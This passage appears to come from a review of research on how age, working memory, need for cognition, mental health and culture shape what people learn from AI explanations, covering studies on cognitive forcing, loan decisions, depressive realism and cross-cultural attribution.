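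Those experiments still compared different generations at a single point in time. The 70-year-olds in the 2009 study were born in the late 1930s, while people who are 70 in 2026 were about 40 when the web became popular. If older people score lower because they grew up without computers, the gap should shrink as new generations reach old age, but it should remain if the cause is that processing slows down with age. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to follow the same people for many years or repeat the same test on each new generation of 70-year-olds.

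Designers can accommodate slower processing without knowing anyone's age. They can remove time limits, let people replay a spoken explanation and keep the text on the screen. These changes would do younger users little harm.

Working memory is harder to design for, and age is a poor guide to it. In the 2009 study, students averaged 2.75 on a working memory test and older people averaged 1.89, but scores varied widely within each group. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen older person would score higher than a randomly chosen student about three times in ten. Age is a much better guide to processing speed. Based on figures from Badham and colleagues, the older person would score higher on that only about once in 18 times.

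## Cognitive ability and the inclination to think hard

Since age is a poor guide to working memory, a designer who cares about memory would do better to measure it directly. But a reader who gets lost in an explanation may have enough memory and simply not want to make the effort. Researchers have separate measures for three things that studies often blur:

- **Capacity** is what people can do when they try. It includes working memory, reasoning and numeracy (skill with numbers).
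- **Disposition** is how much people like to think. The usual measure is a questionnaire on need for cognition.
- **Cognitive reflection** is the habit of checking a first answer. The Cognitive Reflection Test has three questions, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly.

The memory task in the table comes from *Working memory and the need for explainable AI* (Liebherr, Gößwein and colleagues, 2025). The other examples come from *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski, 2020).

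| Characteristic | Example |
|---|---|
| Working memory | Watch three to six numbers appear one by one in a grid of nine boxes, then recall which number was where. |
| Numeracy | A loaded die shows a six twice as often as each other number. How many sixes should 70 throws produce? (20) |
| Need for cognition | "I only think as hard as I have to." (Agreeing lowers the score.) |
| Cognitive reflection | A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? (5 cents, though most people think of 10 first) |

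The reflection test is hard to classify as a measure of either ability or inclination. The Brown Daily Herald's *Consumer behavior study provides marketing insight* (2012) quotes the psychologist Steven Sloman, who sees the score as a sign of how much people rely on intuition, and adds that the test doesn't measure how smart someone is. But the bat-and-ball question also requires arithmetic. Gleaves and colleagues looked for scores that rose and fell together among 38 people, and found that reflection grouped with two numeracy tests. Need for cognition grouped with extraversion and conscientiousness, and the two groupings were almost uncorrelated (0.07). The sample was small, but the result is a reason not to use one of these measures as a substitute for another.

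### How much detail people like

In *Explanation Fiends and Foes*, Fernbach, Sloman and colleagues (2013) studied explanations of how consumer products work. *Consumers differ in desire for explanation, new study says* (2012), a University of Colorado press release, describes their four experiments. In one, 127 online volunteers read about four products at four levels of detail and rated how well they understood them. People with low reflection scores felt they understood the products best after reading less detail, and people with high scores after reading the most.

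In another experiment, some participants had to explain the products themselves. Low scorers began confident but lost their confidence when they tried, while high scorers began more cautiously and didn't change their ratings. The average price low scorers would pay fell from $8 to less than $6, while for high scorers it rose from less than $6 to about $8.50. Fernbach and colleagues argue that low scorers are more prone to the illusion of explanatory depth, the mistaken belief that one understands how something works, and that detail puts them off because it exposes the illusion.

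A company with a product to sell might therefore give low scorers less detail, but doing the same with AI explanations could be a mistake. A loan officer who feels less sure after reading a full account of the bank's model may have realised, correctly, that the model is hard to understand. A shallow account would restore the officer's confidence without teaching them anything. High scorers do prefer more detail and low scorers less, but these preferences come from ratings of understanding, which don't show who learned more from which version.

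Mueller and colleagues brought this work to AI researchers' attention in 2019 and found little research on how individual differences affect explanations. Since then, several experiments have measured cognitive ability or the inclination to think hard in people who use AI.

### Wanting an explanation and feeling that it makes sense

Liebherr and colleagues expected people with more working memory to want AI explanations more, because they have more capacity to think about them. They gave 215 adults in Germany the grid task and asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how important it was to understand three AI systems. One system detected skin cancer, one chose posts for a social media feed, and one set the price of car insurance. Working memory did not correlate significantly with any of the ratings. People cared more about understanding the cancer and insurance systems than the social media system,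 regardless of their working memory.

Participants in this study did not have to understand an explanation. Someone with a poor working memory may want an explanation as much as anyone else but still lose track of it halfway through. The researchers also excluded 22 people with missing data or unusually high or low memory scores, who may have included some of those with the weakest memories.

Gleaves and colleagues came closer to measuring comprehension. Their participants used software that builds machine-learning models automatically, then filled in a questionnaire about it. Those with higher numeracy and reflection scores said they could make more sense of the output, but did not clearly rate themselves as better able to explain how the software had produced it. Need for cognition, grouped with extraversion and similar traits, had no clear link to either rating. Participants were judging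 their own understanding, and the analysis kept whichever predictors fit best, which tends to exaggerate effects in a sample of 38.

In *Inhibitors and Enablers to Explainable AI Success* (Wienrich, Carolus and colleagues, 2022), 90 people, mostly students, played the game *Deal or No Deal* with advice from an AI. The advice came with a complex explanation, a simple one or none. Need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking, seemed to make no difference in a preliminary look at the data, so the researchers left it out of the main analysis. They did not test whether people who enjoy thinking gained more from the complex explanation.

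### Making people think before they see the answer

If people follow bad advice because they don't stop to think, a designer could make them pause. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people on an online labour market. Participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and showed how each compared on carbohydrate and flavour. The AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

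Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, make their own decision first, or wait 30 seconds. Buçinca and colleagues call these obstacles cognitive forcing.

Forcing people to stop before they saw the AI's advice reduced overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice at once picked the same wrong ingredient as the AI 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who had to stop first. Forcing also raised the rate of finding the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from the bad advice. Across all the meals, whether the AI was right or wrong, forcing made no clear difference to accuracy.

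Buçinca and colleagues also worried that an intervention could help everyone and still widen the gap between people, if those who were already doing well gained the most. They gave participants a four-item questionnaire on need for cognition and split them into two groups at the median score. The table shows percentages for the meals where the AI was wrong.

| Result | High need for cognition, advice at once | High, forced to stop | Low need for cognition, advice at once | Low, forced to stop |
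|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | 77 | 57 | 50 | 37 |
| Found the right ingredient | 8 | 29 | 9 | 26 |
| Found the right ingredient and the best replacement | 2 | 11 | 3 | 6 |

Forcing helped both halves find the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 points. The gains differed more for the complete answer, which improved by 9 points among high scorers and 3 among low scorers. Only the 9-point gain was statistically significant, and Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing might increase inequality between users. However, they reported no test of whether the two gains differed. By a rough calculation from their figures, the difference is about 1.4 times its standard error, and it would need to be about twice to be statistically significant, so the wider gap is plausible but unproven.

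High scorers followed the AI's mistakes more often than low scorers did. Low scorers were no better at catching the mistakes, but they more often chose a different wrong ingredient (38% of the time, compared with 16% for high scorers). If researchers measure overreliance as agreement with a wrong AI, they can mistake careless guessing for healthy scepticism.

High scorers trusted the AI less and liked the system less when they had to stop, while low scorers' ratings didn't change. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest stricter forcing for people who get less enjoyment from thinking. This would tailor when people see an explanation rather than what it contains.

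A related experiment by Gajos and Mamykina, also on nutrition, measured learning. As Cau and Spano describe it, people saw an explanation without a recommended answer and then made their own decision. Those with a high need for cognition learned more about the task. This result is more relevant to who learns from explanations, although the participants were learning about food, not about the AI.

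### Making an explanation easy to check

Designers could also make an AI's answers easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. They asked people to find the correct exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

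The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, but did not clearly reduce it in the smaller ones. A route written out as a list of turns did no better than no explanation. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed the AI's mistakes. In another experiment, people also relied less on a wrong AI when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

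Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the highlighted route would help people less if they had a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy thinking, because they would check the AI anyway. They found no clear evidence of this among the 170 people who did the largest mazes. The estimated interaction was 0.35 (95% interval −0.76 to 1.49), so the true effect could go in either direction.

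An exploratory analysis of the medium-sized mazes did find that the explanation made less difference to overreliance among people with a higher need for cognition. In the nutrition experiment, by contrast, people who enjoyed thinking seemed to gain more. Both results could be right. A highlighted route saves effort, so it might help people who dislike effort most, while a forced pause requires effort, so it might help people who are willing to make an effort most. Neither result is well established, so this is only a hypothesis.

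The blue route worked without any questionnaire, which is a good argument for improving the explanation that everyone sees. But it would be hard to copy for loans, because a feature-importance chart contains no sign of a bad decision as obvious as a route through a wall.

### Eight loan decisions

Cau and Spano tested need for cognition in their loan experiment, which was more realistic than tasks involving mazes or meals. Of the 288 participants, 192 saw an explanation in the form of similar cases, a feature-importance chart, an if-then rule or counterfactuals. They expected people with a high need for cognition to decide more accurately and find the task easier.

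They found no significant difference between high and low scorers in accuracy (p = 0.78) or in how difficult they found the decisions (p = 0.47). If low scorers were right 60% of the time, the 95% interval would put high scorers between about 56% and 65%. That rules out a gap close to the size of the one in the nutrition experiment, where high scorers found the right ingredient in 67% of all meals and low scorers in 44%.

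Cau and Spano also found that both groups ranked the applicant's details as most important to their decisions, the explanation second and the AI's prediction and stated confidence last. They had expected people who dislike effort to pay more attention to the prediction and confidence than to the explanation.

This is fairly good evidence that need for cognition had little effect on accuracy in this task. It is much weaker evidence about whether tailoring explanations to people's need for cognition helps, because the planned comparison combined all four kinds of explanation. Only about 48 people saw each kind, roughly 24 high scorers and 24 low scorers, so comparing which explanation suited which group could have detected only a very large difference. Careful thought may also have helped little if the applications didn't contain enough information to show when the AI was wrong.

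### Where memory limits should matter

Few studies of ability or disposition have tested whether people understand the AI itself. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people with more education understood machine-learning explanations more accurately. They were also better at recognising what an explanation left unspecified, while people with less education were more likely to misinterpret it. But education is only a rough guide to reasoning ability, and the result doesn't show that less educated people would do better with a different explanation.

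Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, describe more precisely where memory could limit understanding. They asked 340 people to predict how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms. Some learned from weights, which are numbers to multiply each attribute by before adding up the results. Others learned from a decision tree, a set of branching rules that check, for example, whether a wine's alcohol content is above a certain level. A third group saw a mixture of the two. Participants could see the explanation in only some rounds.

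People who learned from the tree predicted 79% of the mushroom decisions correctly when they could see it and 64% when they couldn't. For wine, the figures were 75% and 64%. Hiding the weights made no significant difference.

To explain such results, the researchers built a computer model of a person using an explanation. In this model, each remembered fact has a level of activation:

Activation = ln(sum of 1/√t over all past uses) − mismatches + random noise

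Here, t is the time since each use, and mismatches are the fact's details that don't fit what the person is trying to recall. The person remembers the fact only if its activation is above their retrieval threshold. Suppose a loan officer read a rule once, 100 seconds ago. Ignoring noise and mismatches, its activation is ln(0.1) = −2.3. If the officer also used the rule 25 and 4 seconds ago, its activation is ln(0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5) = −0.2. An officer with a threshold of −1 would remember the rule in the second case but not the first.

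A decision tree is vulnerable to forgetting because each step depends on the one before. To follow a three-level tree from memory, a person has to recall an attribute, a cut-off and the next branch at each level, or nine facts in all. If each fact independently has a 95% chance of being recalled, the chance of recalling all nine is 0.95⁹, or 63%. Someone using weights can often still get the right answer after forgetting a small one, because the large ones matter more. In the model, a higher retrieval threshold did more harm to simulated people who followed a tree or did the arithmetic than to those who relied on a rough sense of which attributes mattered and in which direction.

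The model also represents willingness to think separately from memory:

Value of a strategy = chance of being right − cost per second × time taken

Two people with equally good memories could use the same explanation differently because one minds the effort more. Suppose a careful strategy takes 10 seconds and is right 80% of the time, while a shortcut takes 3 seconds and is right 65% of the time. If a strategy's value is its accuracy minus 0.01 for each second of effort, the careful strategy is worth 0.70 and the shortcut 0.62. For someone who minds the effort more, the penalty might be 0.03 per second. The values are then 0.50 and 0.56, so the shortcut is the better choice.

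The model reproduced average accuracy to within about 2 percentage points. But Rawshan and colleagues didn't test anyone's working memory. They estimated each person's retrieval threshold from the same 40 predictions that the model was meant to explain, so nobody knows whether people with poor working memories have higher thresholds. Larger trees and longer lists of weights also made no significant difference to accuracy, which is surprising if memory was the main problem.

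Even so, designers can apply the simplest result without testing anyone's memory. Keeping a decision tree on the screen while people use it should help most readers, and probably those with poor memories most.

### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Need for cognition could relate differently to wanting explanations, feeling that one understands, and making a correct decision about a meal. Trust alone can also change decisions, as Baer and colleagues point out, so people who enjoy thinking might follow an AI less often without having a better mental model of it.

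Median splits also make effects harder to detect. Buçinca et al. and Cau and Spano both divided people into high and low scorers, which treats someone just above the median the same as the highest scorer. If scores follow a bell curve, a true correlation of 0.30 shrinks to about 0.24 after a median split. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 135 people instead of 85. The median also differs between samples, so the same person could count as a high scorer in one study and a low scorer in another.

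Difficulty may matter too. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that the largest mazes were so hard that even people who like thinking relied on the AI. Cau and Spano similarly suggest that differences in need for cognition fade as tasks become more complex. If these explanations are right, need for cognition should matter most on moderately difficult tasks, since people need little help on easy ones. However, the researchers proposed these explanations after seeing their results, so the prediction still needs testing.

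Finally, most of the participants were students or online workers, and some studies removed the people who struggled most. In the nutrition experiment, about 93% of those who reported their education had a degree or were studying for one. Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people who failed a simple comprehension check, nearly as many as the 340 they kept. If a study included no one from the lower half of the ability range, it couldn't show how to explain an AI to those people. A correlation of 0.30 between ability and understanding would also shrink to about 0.19, and researchers would need about 220 people to detect it.

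## Mental health

Psychologists have studied for decades how people with depression, anxiety and psychosis learn from repeated cases, but they used buttons, lights and sounds, not AI. Nobody seems to have tested what people with these conditions, or with ADHD or autism, learn from AI explanations. The argument that mental health affects this learning is therefore based mostly on inference.

*Medically-oriented design for explainable AI for stress prediction from physiological measurements* comes closest to a direct test, but it relies on psychiatrists' opinions about patients. It describes a report that explains an AI's predictions of stress. Three psychiatrists rated the report's contents as moderately to extremely useful for helping them and their patients understand the model's decisions. They agreed that the report gave psychiatrists the explanation they needed, but two doubted that it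 would do the same for patients. They may be right, but finding out what patients would learn requires testing patients. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* also focuses on clinicians, and discusses when explanations raise or lower their trust.

AI researchers may know little about neurodivergent people, such as those with autism or ADHD. In interviews for *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), one researcher said, "I guess those populations are not really my expertise." Another left humour out of a system in case neurodivergent users misread it, and a third assumed that a chatbot would suit them because it gave simple answers. None of them had examined these users' needs in their own studies.

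*Interface Design For Autism In An Ever-Updating World* (2024) compared how autistic and neurotypical users reacted to seven changes to an interface, because people with autism can find change hard to cope with. The study wasn't about AI explanations, but the same difficulty could arise when a system shortens its explanations as people gain experience, because the interface keeps changing. Some autistic users might do better if they decided when the explanations changed, though nobody has tested this.

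### Diagnosis, symptoms, temperament and fear of AI

Researchers use similar words for quite different things, and a finding about one may not apply to the others:

- A diagnosis is a clinician's judgement that someone meets the criteria for a disorder, such as major depression.
- Symptom scores come from questionnaires that anyone can fill in. The Beck Depression Inventory, for example, has 21 items and gives a score from 0 to 63.
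- Neuroticism is a personality trait, and people can score high on it all their lives without having a disorder.
- AI anxiety is fear of the changes that AI brings to a person's life.

Many studies of "depressed" people measured only symptoms, and often mild ones. In the first experiment in *To neglect or integrate contingency information from outside the task frame* (2017), Msetfi, Byrom and Murphy recruited 157 participants at two universities and put the 60 who scored above 5 out of 63 in the high-symptom group.

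Evidence about neuroticism can't replace evidence about anxiety disorders. *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology* describes research in which people higher in neuroticism felt less affinity for technology, and people with less affinity for technology trusted automated driving less. These findings don't show how a person with panic disorder would react to automated driving.

### A button, a light and the illusion of control

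In each round of the classic learning task, people choose whether to press a button and then see whether a light comes on. At the end, they estimate how much control they had over the light. The experimenter sets the contingency (ΔP) in advance, so there is a correct answer to compare their estimates with. Mutter, DeCaro and Plumlee used a similar task, with a space bar and a flashing triangle, to compare age groups.

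Suppose someone plays 40 rounds and presses in half of them:

| | Light came on | Light stayed off |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed | 15 | 5 |
| Didn't press | 15 | 5 |

ΔP = 15/20 − 15/20 = 0

When pressing a button has no effect on whether a light comes on, many people still report a moderate degree of control, which psychologists call the illusion of control. According to research reviewed in *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning*, people's judgements of control are closer to zero when the light rarely comes on than when it often does, even though the button has no effect in either case (ΔP is zero).

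People may make this mistake because they don't treat all four cells equally. Msetfi and colleagues cite experiments in which participants gave most weight to rounds where both events happened and least to rounds where neither did. Suppose a participant gives the four cells weights of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, reading the table from left to right and top to bottom. Rounds with both events or neither count as evidence of control, and the others count against it:

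(15 × 1) − (5 × 0.8) − (15 × 0.6) + (5 × 0.4) = 15 − 4 − 9 + 2 = 4

With equal weights, the total would be zero. If the light came on in only a quarter of the rounds, the same unequal weights would give −4, and the participant would have no impression of control.

AI users could make the same mistake. Suppose a bank's AI gives long explanations for half its recommendations and short ones for the rest, and is right 15 times out of 20 either way. The length of an explanation then doesn't predict whether the AI is right. But because the AI is usually right, a loan officer will see many long explanations followed by good decisions and may come to trust the long ones more.

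### Depressive realism

In 1979 the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students to judge how much control a button gave them over a light. According to *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* (Byrom, 2013), depressed students correctly judged that they had no control, while the others thought they had some. Alloy and Abramson called the depressed students "sadder but wiser", and the idea that depressed people judge their control more accurately became known as depressive realism. If it applied to AI, a depressed loan officer would be less likely to take long explanations as a good sign.

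*Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*, a later study, found a similar but small effect. People with few depressive symptoms rated their control over an outcome at 14.9 on average, and people with more symptoms rated it at 1.2. The correct rating was zero. Symptoms explained about 4% of the variation in ratings, with an interval from almost zero to 13%. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with few symptoms would give a higher rating than one with more symptoms only about 60% of the time.

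Researchers also disagree about the cause. Msetfi, Murphy and colleagues (2005), in *Depressive realism and outcome density bias in contingency judgements*, found that the difference between depressed and other people appeared only when there were long pauses between rounds. During a pause, nobody presses and no light comes on. Suppose the person in the table also sits through 20 such pauses and counts them as rounds without a press:

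ΔP = 15/20 − 15/40 = 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375

Byrom points out that someone who counts the pauses is therefore right to report some control. Msetfi and colleagues concluded that depressed people take less account of the context, not that they judge better. In follow-up experiments, Msetfi, Murphy and Simpson again found that longer pauses raised the ratings of people who weren't depressed (*Depressive realism and the effect of intertrial interval on judgements*, 2007).

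In the 2017 experiments, however, mildly depressed people gave earlier cases too much weight in some conditions, although Msetfi and colleagues had expected them to neglect those cases. Participants had to predict the sound of an explosion, which followed a triangle on all 20 occasions and never came without one, so ΔP was 1. Some had already seen the triangle 80 times with no explosion. With those earlier cases included, the explosion followed only 20 of 100 triangles, and ΔP was 0.2.

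Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2012) offer a simpler explanation in *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, that depressed people press less. Suppose the light comes on in three-quarters of rounds whatever anyone does. Someone who presses in 32 rounds will see the light follow a press 24 times, while someone who presses in 8 rounds will see this only 6 times and so have far fewer coincidences to be misled by.

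Pessimism could also look like good judgement, because a person who always gives low estimates will be right whenever the correct answer is zero. The patients in *Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010) had major depression, not just high symptom scores. When they had no control, they were less likely than other people to overestimate it, but this was largely because they thought they had received fewer rewards. When they did have control, they underestimated it.

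### The failed replication

In *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), Dev, Moore and colleagues repeated the button task with 246 online workers and 134 students, after registering their plan. They found no evidence that depressive symptoms were related to the illusion of control. According to SciTechDaily, participants played 40 rounds in one of three conditions. In two, the button did nothing, and the light came on either a quarter or three-quarters of the time. In the third, the button gave some control. Online workers with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control, the opposite of the 1979 result, though the researchers suspect that anxiety was responsible. Among the students, symptoms made little difference.

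Alloy doesn't accept that this refutes the original finding. According to Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*, she objected that the new team had repeated only one of the four original experiments, the one with the weakest results, and had measured depression before the day of the task. She also noted that participants without depression had shown no illusion of control. This last objection is serious, because the experiment can't test whether depression reduces the illusion if people without depression don't show it. But it doesn't explain why the online workers with more symptoms overestimated their control.

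Dev and colleagues also asked for estimates throughout the task, while the original experimenters waited until the end. Alloy thinks such differences might account for the result. If frequent questions weaken the illusion, perhaps because people start keeping count, a bank could occasionally ask all its loan officers how often the AI had been right after a long explanation. This would be worth testing, and the bank wouldn't need to know about anyone's mental health.

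The replication could have missed a small effect. If the researchers divided the online workers equally, about 164 had no control over the light, which gave roughly a 73% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the phone study. But other evidence also suggests the effect is small or fragile. Jordan News mentions a 2012 meta-analysis of 75 studies that found a small overall effect, which varied with the method. In *Accounting for depressive realism in contingency judgments*, the effect appeared only when people had to choose explicitly between "pressing" and "not pressing". *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* found that frequent outcomes misled patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder as much as anyone else, although the patients had more depressive symptoms. *Moderately More Than You Wanted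 To Know: Depressive Realism*, a review on the forum LessWrong, describes research in which the effect weakened as studies became more realistic. Alloy herself says depressed people are more accurate only under certain conditions.

The rival accounts make different predictions about a loan officer who is learning to tell when the AI is wrong. The table covers two cases. In the first, the length of an explanation is unrelated to the AI's accuracy (ΔP = 0). In the second, length is a good guide, because the AI is right 18 times out of 20 after a long explanation and 10 times out of 20 after a short one (ΔP = 0.40). All the entries are predictions, because nobody has run the experiment.

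| If depressed people... | Length is no guide | Length is a good guide |
|---|---|---|
| judge contingencies better | They see that there is no link | They judge the link accurately |
| are more pessimistic | They see that there is no link | They underestimate the link |
| take part less actively | They are misled less, if they open fewer explanations | They learn the link more slowly |
| learn as others do | They are misled as often as anyone | They judge the link as well as anyone |

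An experimenter who tested only the first case couldn't tell good judgement from pessimism. The difference matters to a bank because a pessimistic officer would reject good advice as well as bad.

In *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias rather than a realistic view of the world*, Dolan (2026) reports that participants with depressive symptoms were too pessimistic about good future events. They became more hopeful after good news, but the change was fragile. If the same applies to AI, a depressed user might trust a system more after learning that an update had made it more reliable, then lose that trust after one mistake.

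These findings may not carry over to AI, because the button task is about a person's own control. A loan officer who watches an AI sort applications isn't controlling anything, so feelings of helplessness may not matter. The button task is more like using a chatbot, where people reword a request, get a better answer, and have to decide whether the rewording helped.

### Schizotypy and psychosis

Schizotypy is a set of traits in the general population that resemble mild symptoms of psychosis, such as odd beliefs or social withdrawal. In their review *Contingencias como Modelos de Causalidad en Psicopatología*, Castiello and Murphy (2024) report that people with psychosis or high schizotypy are less sensitive to the link between their actions and what follows. They may therefore be slower to learn which ways of using an AI get good results.

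Other differences concern which cues people learn about. Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with the Rescorla-Wagner model, which Byrom and Murphy, in *Individual differences are more than a Gene x Environment interaction*, use to show how two people could learn different amounts from the same events:

Change in association = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

Here, α is how noticeable the cue is, β is how much the outcome matters to the person, and λ is the strongest association the outcome can support. ΣV is how strongly all the cues present already predict the outcome. The part in brackets is the surprise, so people learn nothing from an outcome they fully expected.

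Suppose a loan officer already knows that the bank's AI refuses everyone with a missed payment, so ΣV and λ are both 1. The AI then refuses an applicant who has a missed payment and a new address. If α × β is 0.3, the officer's association between new addresses and refusal changes by 0.3 × (1 − 1) = 0. The missed payment has blocked learning about the address, which is sensible because the officer already expected the refusal.

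Byrom reports that people with schizophrenia show less blocking, particularly those with more negative symptoms, such as a lack of pleasure or motivation. People in the general population who score high on the corresponding part of schizotypy also show less blocking. One interpretation is that both groups work out the surprise for each cue separately. The officer's association between new addresses and refusal would then rise by 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.30 after the first case and reach 0.51 after the second, though neither case gave any reason to think the address mattered.

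This suggests that such users will come to believe the AI relies on irrelevant details. A feature-importance chart could correct that belief by showing a near-zero bar for an irrelevant detail such as the address, so these users might gain more than other people from the same chart.

Schizophrenia might make it easier to notice some changes in an AI's mistakes. Most people are slow to learn about a cue that was irrelevant in the past, an effect called latent inhibition, and Byrom reports that this effect is weaker in schizophrenia. Suppose an AI's mistakes have been unrelated to applicants' ages for a year, and then an update makes it unreliable for people under 25. Officers who had learned to ignore age might take a while to notice, but someone with weaker latent inhibition might notice sooner.

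### Anxiety and self-doubt

Anxiety could affect how many of an AI's answers people distrust after it makes mistakes. Byrom describes a study by Baas in which a signal warned people of something unpleasant. People who didn't work out what the signal meant were more afraid of the whole setting than those who did. By analogy, a user who can't tell which cases an AI gets wrong may distrust all its answers, and a note about where it tends to fail could prevent this. But in Baas's study, people with more anxious temperaments were no more likely to fail to work out what the signal meant, so there is little reason to show the note only to anxious users.

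Anxious people may also underrate what they have learned. PsyPost's *Anxious-depressed individuals underestimate themselves even when they're right* describes research in which people with symptoms of anxiety and depression were underconfident about their performance. They responded normally to feedback from others, but seemed to overlook the times when they felt capable. Fox and colleagues (2023) found that treatment for anxiety or depression raised people's confidence as their symptoms improved.

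In a study of AI explanations, then, people with these symptoms might score as well as others on a test of understanding but rate their own understanding lower. A designer who relied on those ratings would give them a simpler explanation than they needed. Telling them how many of the AI's decisions they had predicted correctly would probably help more.

### Anxiety about AI

*Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a review for psychiatrists, describes AI anxiety as a response to stress that can make existing problems worse. It is not a psychiatric diagnosis. It includes worries about keeping up with the technology, losing a job, losing control to systems that make decisions nobody can explain, the blurring line between people and machines, and the future of humanity. Some of these worries are realistic, and Jo advises clinicians to distinguish them from fears that are out of proportion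 to the threat.

The best figures on AI anxiety come from Germany. In *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, Hajek, Zwar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,270 people aged 18 to 74, chosen to match the population by age, sex and region. The scale has 21 statements, each rated from 1 to 7, so totals run from 21 to 147. The average total was 69.6, or about 3.3 per statement, which is slightly on the side of disagreement. Scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32.6.

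AI anxiety correlated moderately with symptoms of general anxiety (0.34) and depression (0.32). If the scores roughly follow bell curves, about 61% of people with above-average anxiety symptoms would also have above-average AI anxiety, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated, so a designer who guessed one from the other would often be wrong. AI anxiety was also higher among older people and those with less education, so a study that found less learning among anxious users would have to rule out age and education as the cause.

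AI anxiety could make explanations more or less useful. Several statements on the scale are about fear of learning how AI works or of reading an AI product's instructions. People who agree with those statements may never open an explanation, but someone who mainly fears decisions that nobody can explain may badly want one. A total score doesn't distinguish between these fears, so researchers studying who benefits from explanations should analyze the statements about learning separately.

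*AI Dependency, Academic Self-Efficacy, and Depressive Symptoms Among Medical Students*, a survey of 207 students in Saudi Arabia, found that those who depended more on AI had more depressive symptoms. The survey can't show which came first, but the link is a reason for designers not to assume that people with depression are rare among heavy users.

### People whom studies leave out

Researchers sometimes exclude people with psychological disorders, whose data could help answer these questions. Liebherr and colleagues looked for a link between working memory and wanting AI explanations, and accepted only participants without a psychological disorder. That makes sense in a study of memory, since a disorder might affect the scores, but the results then apply only to people without one.

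Most studies of the general public probably include some people with depression or anxiety without recording it. Researchers could check for both with short questionnaires, such as those Hajek and colleagues used, which have nine questions on depressive symptoms and seven on anxiety.

Adding a questionnaire to an ordinary experiment would rarely be enough to detect whether mental health changes what people learn from explanations, though, because few participants would have severe symptoms. If one in ten has them, researchers need nearly three times as many people to detect an interaction as they would with two equal groups. In the comment-moderation experiment, the number needed to detect a small interaction would rise from 2,400 to about 6,700. Researchers would need far fewer people if they deliberately recruited equal numbers with and without a diagnosis.

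## Culture

Culture here means the attitudes, values and habits that a group shares and passes on to the next generation. Few researchers have compared how well people in different countries understand AI explanations, although online platforms let them recruit participants in many countries. The argument that culture matters is therefore based mostly on experiments without AI, in which people explained someone else's behaviour or sorted objects into groups.

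### Character or situation

When a driver runs a red light, an observer may explain it by the driver's recklessness or by an emergency. Cultural psychologists have often reported that Americans favour explanations based on the person's character or opinions, while people in East Asia give more weight to the situation.

In 2002, Miyamoto and Kitayama had 58 American and 49 Japanese students each read an essay for or against the death penalty. The students were told that the writer had not chosen which side to argue, which made the essay weak evidence of the writer's real opinion. They then estimated that opinion from 1 (against) to 15 (in favour). The Americans still rated writers of essays in favour at 10.8 and writers of essays against at 3.3, a gap of 7.5 points. The Japanese students' ratings were 9.3 and 7.0, a gap of 2.3 points that was not statistically significant.

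*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with 7,197 people as part of a project covering 36 countries and territories. It compared samples from "WEIRD" countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) with samples from less WEIRD ones. Both groups assumed strongly, and to almost exactly the same degree, that writers believed what they had written.

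Carstensen, Cao and colleagues (2024) did find a cultural difference using a different test. In *Cognitive diversity in context*, they told American and Chinese children aged 3 to 12 about two children who both jumped into a pool but refused to play on a bicycle. They then asked whether each child was the kind of person who gets scared or whether the bicycle was dangerous. Chinese children gave more situational explanations, averaging 0.82 compared with 0.58 for American children. The same research group had earlier found a difference in the expected direction among adults, although only 5 of the 12 cultural differences they tested in that project held up.

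When a researcher offers both situational explanations and explanations based on character, people in China may choose the situational ones more often, but this doesn't mean that people outside the West generally ignore character. Bender and Beller describe culture's role in how people think about causes as rarely studied and poorly understood.

### Rules or resemblance

The second finding is about how people sort things, which could matter for AI explanations because some state a rule and others show similar past cases. In another 2002 experiment, Norenzayan, Smith and colleagues showed people a new object, such as a flower, and two groups of four. The new flower shared one feature, such as stem length, with every flower in one group. It looked more like the flowers in the other group overall, but shared no single feature with all of them.

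The researchers asked two-thirds of the participants which group the object belonged to. European Americans chose the group with the shared feature 69% of the time and East Asians 70%. The researchers asked the remaining third which group the object was more similar to. European Americans again chose the group with the shared feature 69% of the time, but East Asians did so only 41% of the time and Asian Americans 46%.

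When Klein and colleagues repeated this experiment with 7,396 people, participants followed the rule 64% of the time when asked about belonging and 44% when asked about similarity. The table compares the results of both experiments with those of their replications, in standard deviations.

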